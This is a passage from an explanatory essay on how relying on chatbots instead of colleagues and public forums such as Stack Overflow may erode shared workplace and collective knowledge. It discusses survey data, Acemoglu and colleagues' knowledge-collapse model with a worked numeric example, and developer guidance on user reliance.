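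Surveys like MyIQ's have a related weakness, since they ask people to judge what changed and why. Someone who has fewer conversations at work may have started using a chatbot and working from home in the same year. Researchers could separate these causes by giving chatbots to a random selection of teams and counting messages and meetings in all of them. MindLounge describes a study that made such counts for remote work, using data on 61,182 Microsoft employees in the first half of 2020. It estimated that working from home cut the time people spent collaborating with other groups by about a quarter. The nearest equivalent for AI is a 2024 working paper on open-source programmers, who shifted towards working alone after getting access to GitHub Copilot. Two of its authors worked at Microsoft and GitHub, and volunteers on an open-source project may behave differently from people in an office.

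### What a colleague adds to the answer

When someone asks a colleague how to freeze the top row of a spreadsheet, the colleague may also mention that the department is about to switch software. MindLounge uses this example to explain a 1973 paper by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. He interviewed 54 people in a Boston suburb who had recently found jobs through a personal contact, and only 16.7% of them saw that contact at least twice a week. Close friends tend to know the same things, so news often comes from acquaintances. A 2022 study of experiments on LinkedIn, covering more than 20 million people, also found that weaker ties led to new jobs more often than strong ones, although moderately weak ties worked better than the weakest.

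A chatbot can volunteer information too, as Copilot did for the students who had forgotten how to save their changes. But it can't pass on information that nobody has written down or given it access to, such as a supplier's three late deliveries this month. People ask for what they know they need, so they may never notice that this kind of information has stopped reaching them.

The colleague who is asked also learns something. A senior pharmacist who gets the same question from three new assistants may realise that the instructions are unclear and rewrite them. If the assistants ask a chatbot instead, each gets an answer, but the instructions stay unclear.

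Mentoring often begins with small questions of this kind. In the MyIQ survey, 46% said they knew less about how their colleagues think and approach problems. TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* adds that 38% thought newer employees had fewer natural opportunities to build relationships. A third of the workers in the Clutch survey noticed less mentoring. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but added that they "get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster". Even if that is right, the juniors may lose the chance to see how an experienced person decides which problem to look at first, and the senior engineer may know less about whom to trust with a difficult job.

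### Fewer questions on public sites

A colleague's answer helps one person, or perhaps a few who overhear it. On Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions for anyone to answer, a good answer can help thousands of people, and readers can correct it, as they can on Wikipedia. A chatbot's answer to the same question stays in one person's account.

*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow fell 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 25,566 in December 2024. An earlier study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a 25% decline in activity within six months of ChatGPT's release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) notes that the largest drops in that study were in posts about the most widely used programming languages, which are also the most common in language models' training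 data.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at which questions disappeared. They had an AI system sort 54,600 questions about Python into three levels of difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The easy questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where chatbots had plenty of text to learn from. The same analysis of topics for 2019 to 2022 found no similar shift, which supports the view that chatbots caused the later one.

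Advanced questions can make up a larger share of the total even as people post fewer of them. If Python questions fell by about three-quarters, as questions on the whole site did, the number of advanced ones fell slightly. Losing basic questions may do little harm at first, because the old answers to questions such as how to write a loop are still there. The harm is greater when software changes and the old answers stop working.

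Some of these sites were in trouble before chatbots arrived. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* calls AI an accelerant rather than the sole cause, but its evidence is weak, because the layoffs it cites at Stack Overflow's parent company came in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) offers better evidence from a sister site for people who write programs for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The site's most experienced users were already leaving. Members with a reputation score of at least 10,000 wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022. Questions then fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. Waits may have grown simply because the questions that still reach the site are the ones a chatbot couldn't answer.

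People on Reddit seem to have kept asking each other for information. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined communities where people do this and could rule out any fall of more than 3.4% after ChatGPT's launch. That conflicts with an earlier estimate of an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities, and is well below the 25% fall on Stack Overflow. The main comparison ended before the summer of 2023, when many communities restricted posting to protest Reddit's new prices for access to its data, so it covers only the first, weaker chatbots. Still, Stack Overflow was losing questions quickly in those same months. Perhaps people on Reddit want to hear from someone who has been in their situation, while a programmer with an error message mostly wants to fix the error.

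Chatbots depend on these public answers too. Han and colleagues point out that developers trained earlier models, such as the first LLaMA, partly on text from Stack Overflow and its sister sites, and that OpenAI made a deal for Stack Overflow's content in 2024. The experiment with the browser extension showed that other websites lose visitors when an AI summary answers a search. Some may publish less as a result.

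### How good private answers could shrink shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of how this might go wrong. They distinguish general knowledge, which a whole community can share, from knowledge of a person's own circumstances. An investor, for example, needs to understand what a bond is and also how much risk they can afford. Their argument has five steps:

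1. Good decisions need both kinds of knowledge, and each makes the other more useful.
2. When people make an effort to learn, they pick up both at once. Some of what they find out also adds to the community's general knowledge.
3. They ignore this benefit to others when they decide how much effort to make, so they learn less than would be best for everyone even without AI.
4. AI gives them advice about their own circumstances, so they have less reason to make the effort.
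5. General knowledge goes out of date, and if fewer people learn, nobody replaces it. Learning then becomes less worthwhile still.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the last two steps can feed each other. Suppose shop owners need to fix problems with their software every year, and a complete fix is worth $100. Let G be the share of the necessary general knowledge that is public and up to date. Owners who spend $20 worth of effort on learning work out everything about their own set-up, so they gain 100G − 20. Owners who rely on AI spend nothing and get a share a of what they need to know about their set-up, so they gain 100G × a. They will therefore learn only if

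100 × G × (1 − a) > 20

Each year a fifth of public knowledge (G) goes out of date. If everybody learns, they add 16 percentage points, which keeps G at 80%.

| Share of the owner's set-up that AI covers (a) | Owners learn if G is above | What happens from G = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | Stays at 80% |
| 50% | 40% | Stays at 80% |
| 70% | 67% | Stays at 80%, unless a shock takes it below 67% |
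| 80% | 100% | Falls towards zero |

With AI that covers 80%, owners are better off in the first year, because they gain $64 without effort instead of $60 with effort. But they have stopped learning, so G drops to 64% and they gain only $51 in the second year. By the fifth year they gain about $26. No individual owner made a mistake, because learning would have left that owner worse off at each point.

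The full model behaves in much the same way. If people cut back their learning sharply enough, a community can settle at a high level of general knowledge or at none. More accurate AI makes it easier to end up with none, and above some level of accuracy that is the only possible long-run outcome. The full model also lets people vary their effort and combine AI advice with what they have learned themselves, so moderately accurate AI can leave them better off in the long run, which it can't in the shop example.

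The outcome depends heavily on how sharply people cut back on learning. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that summaries of the paper often leave this condition out. In the shop example, all the owners stop learning at the same time. If compulsory training, for instance, kept a quarter of them learning, G would settle at 20% instead of disappearing. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, makes the same point about professions with mandatory training.

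Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical, make one choice each and never overlap. Real communities contain people of different ages, some of whom enjoy learning or teaching whether or not they are rewarded for it. Robbins argues that including older people would change the model's main results on stability. This objection is serious for a family or a profession, where the old teach the young, but weaker for the Ethereum site, where the experienced members left.

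Acemoglu and colleagues also assume in their model that AI can't fully replace what people find out. They show that if AI generates useful new data of its own, general knowledge still shrinks but no longer vanishes. As AI does more original research, the assumption becomes harder to defend for subjects such as mathematics and protein design. It remains plausible for facts that someone has to be there to notice, such as that a new version of a till system crashes when a customer pays in two currencies.

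People can also notice that an answer has failed. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of a population that can learn directly, copy one another or copy an AI. The simulation builds on Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying may leave a population no better off because copiers spread outdated information. The paradox remained when people could copy an AI, but disappeared when they went back to learning for themselves after a copied answer failed. Going back to direct learning works for broken code but less well for advice whose results nobody sees.

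The fall in Stack Overflow questions fits Acemoglu's model but doesn't confirm it, because the model is about learning, and people who ask fewer questions in public may still be learning in private. Nobody has measured whether programmers as a group now know less about the tools they use. Advanced questions have survived, which suggests that people still make an effort where chatbots fail.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that governments could deliberately make AI advice less precise to preserve people's reasons to learn. The Stone Center's summary describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, meaning systems that give tailored advice or act on a user's behalf, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. This would be hard to defend to a patient who got a worse answer about a blood thinner so that others would keep studying. The model also supports helping people share what they find out,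 which is a much easier policy. If better forums let the shop owners add 20 points a year instead of 16, they would keep learning until AI covered 80% of their set-up rather than 75%. A company could ask staff to post a chatbot's answer, and whether it worked, where colleagues can see and correct it.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a companion paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that doing this pooling through a single global AI system instead of several specialised ones makes learning worse on at least one question, while systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve it. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* uses "knowledge collapse" for a different danger. Language models tend to produce typical answers, so people who rely on them may lose sight of unusual ideas even if they learn as much as before.

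### People with no one to ask

All of this assumes there was somebody to ask. Most of ChatGPT's health conversations take place when clinics are closed, and many work questions come up when colleagues are busy or asleep. Newser's *Survey reveals why we turn to AI instead of a co-worker* reports a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. When asked why they used AI instead of a colleague, 42% said it was available at any hour.

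Other people have colleagues but are afraid to ask them. In the Clutch survey, 76% had asked AI a work question at least once because they would have been embarrassed to ask a person. Usually they wanted to know what a term meant or how to do something. *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that workers were 17 times more likely to ask an AI agent an obvious question than to ask their manager. In the Australian survey, 28% of employees said they used AI partly because they didn't want to bother a colleague. This reluctance matters most for newcomers and people working in a second language, who have the most basic questions and often the most to lose by looking incompetent.

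In these cases the chatbot mostly replaces silence or guesswork. A new pharmacy assistant who doesn't dare ask what "contraindicated" means is much better off asking a chatbot than not knowing, and so are the customers. Colleagues also get fewer interruptions.

Newcomers who use a chatbot because they are afraid to ask colleagues lose something if that fear would have faded. Many find out by asking that nobody minds, and then ask about harder things. A chatbot lets them put this off. It also hides the problem from a manager who has made people afraid to ask. But giving up the chatbot would mean some embarrassment now for a nervous newcomer in return for a benefit later, and managers are better placed to fix the problem by making questions welcome.

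### What developers tell their models

Developers can influence whether a chatbot encourages users to rely on it alone or to talk to other people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under it, reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

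In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on "real-world ties" to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The guidance discourages language that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. That month OpenAI also reported an automated test on difficult conversations that showed signs of emotional reliance, in which an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. This shows that developers can change such behaviour quickly once they try. But OpenAI defined the desired behaviour and ran the test itself, and good replies in test conversations don't show that users went on to contact friends.

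Both companies' guidance is mainly about lonely people and learners. It is much less help with the pharmacy assistant, who isn't emotionally dependent and would happily endorse getting a quick answer. Much of the loss falls on the pharmacy assistant's colleagues, who aren't part of the conversation with the chatbot.

Employers can do more about this by setting up AI tools to sometimes send employees back to colleagues instead of always answering directly, a recommendation reported in Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'*. If the tool did this with every question, embarrassed newcomers would stop using it. Referring employees to colleagues makes more sense for questions about the company itself, such as why it does something a certain way or who is responsible for it. On these questions, 67% of the workers in the Clutch survey put their trust in a co-worker. The tool could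 explain a spreadsheet formula itself but, for a question about an odd rule in the returns policy, name the person who wrote the rule.
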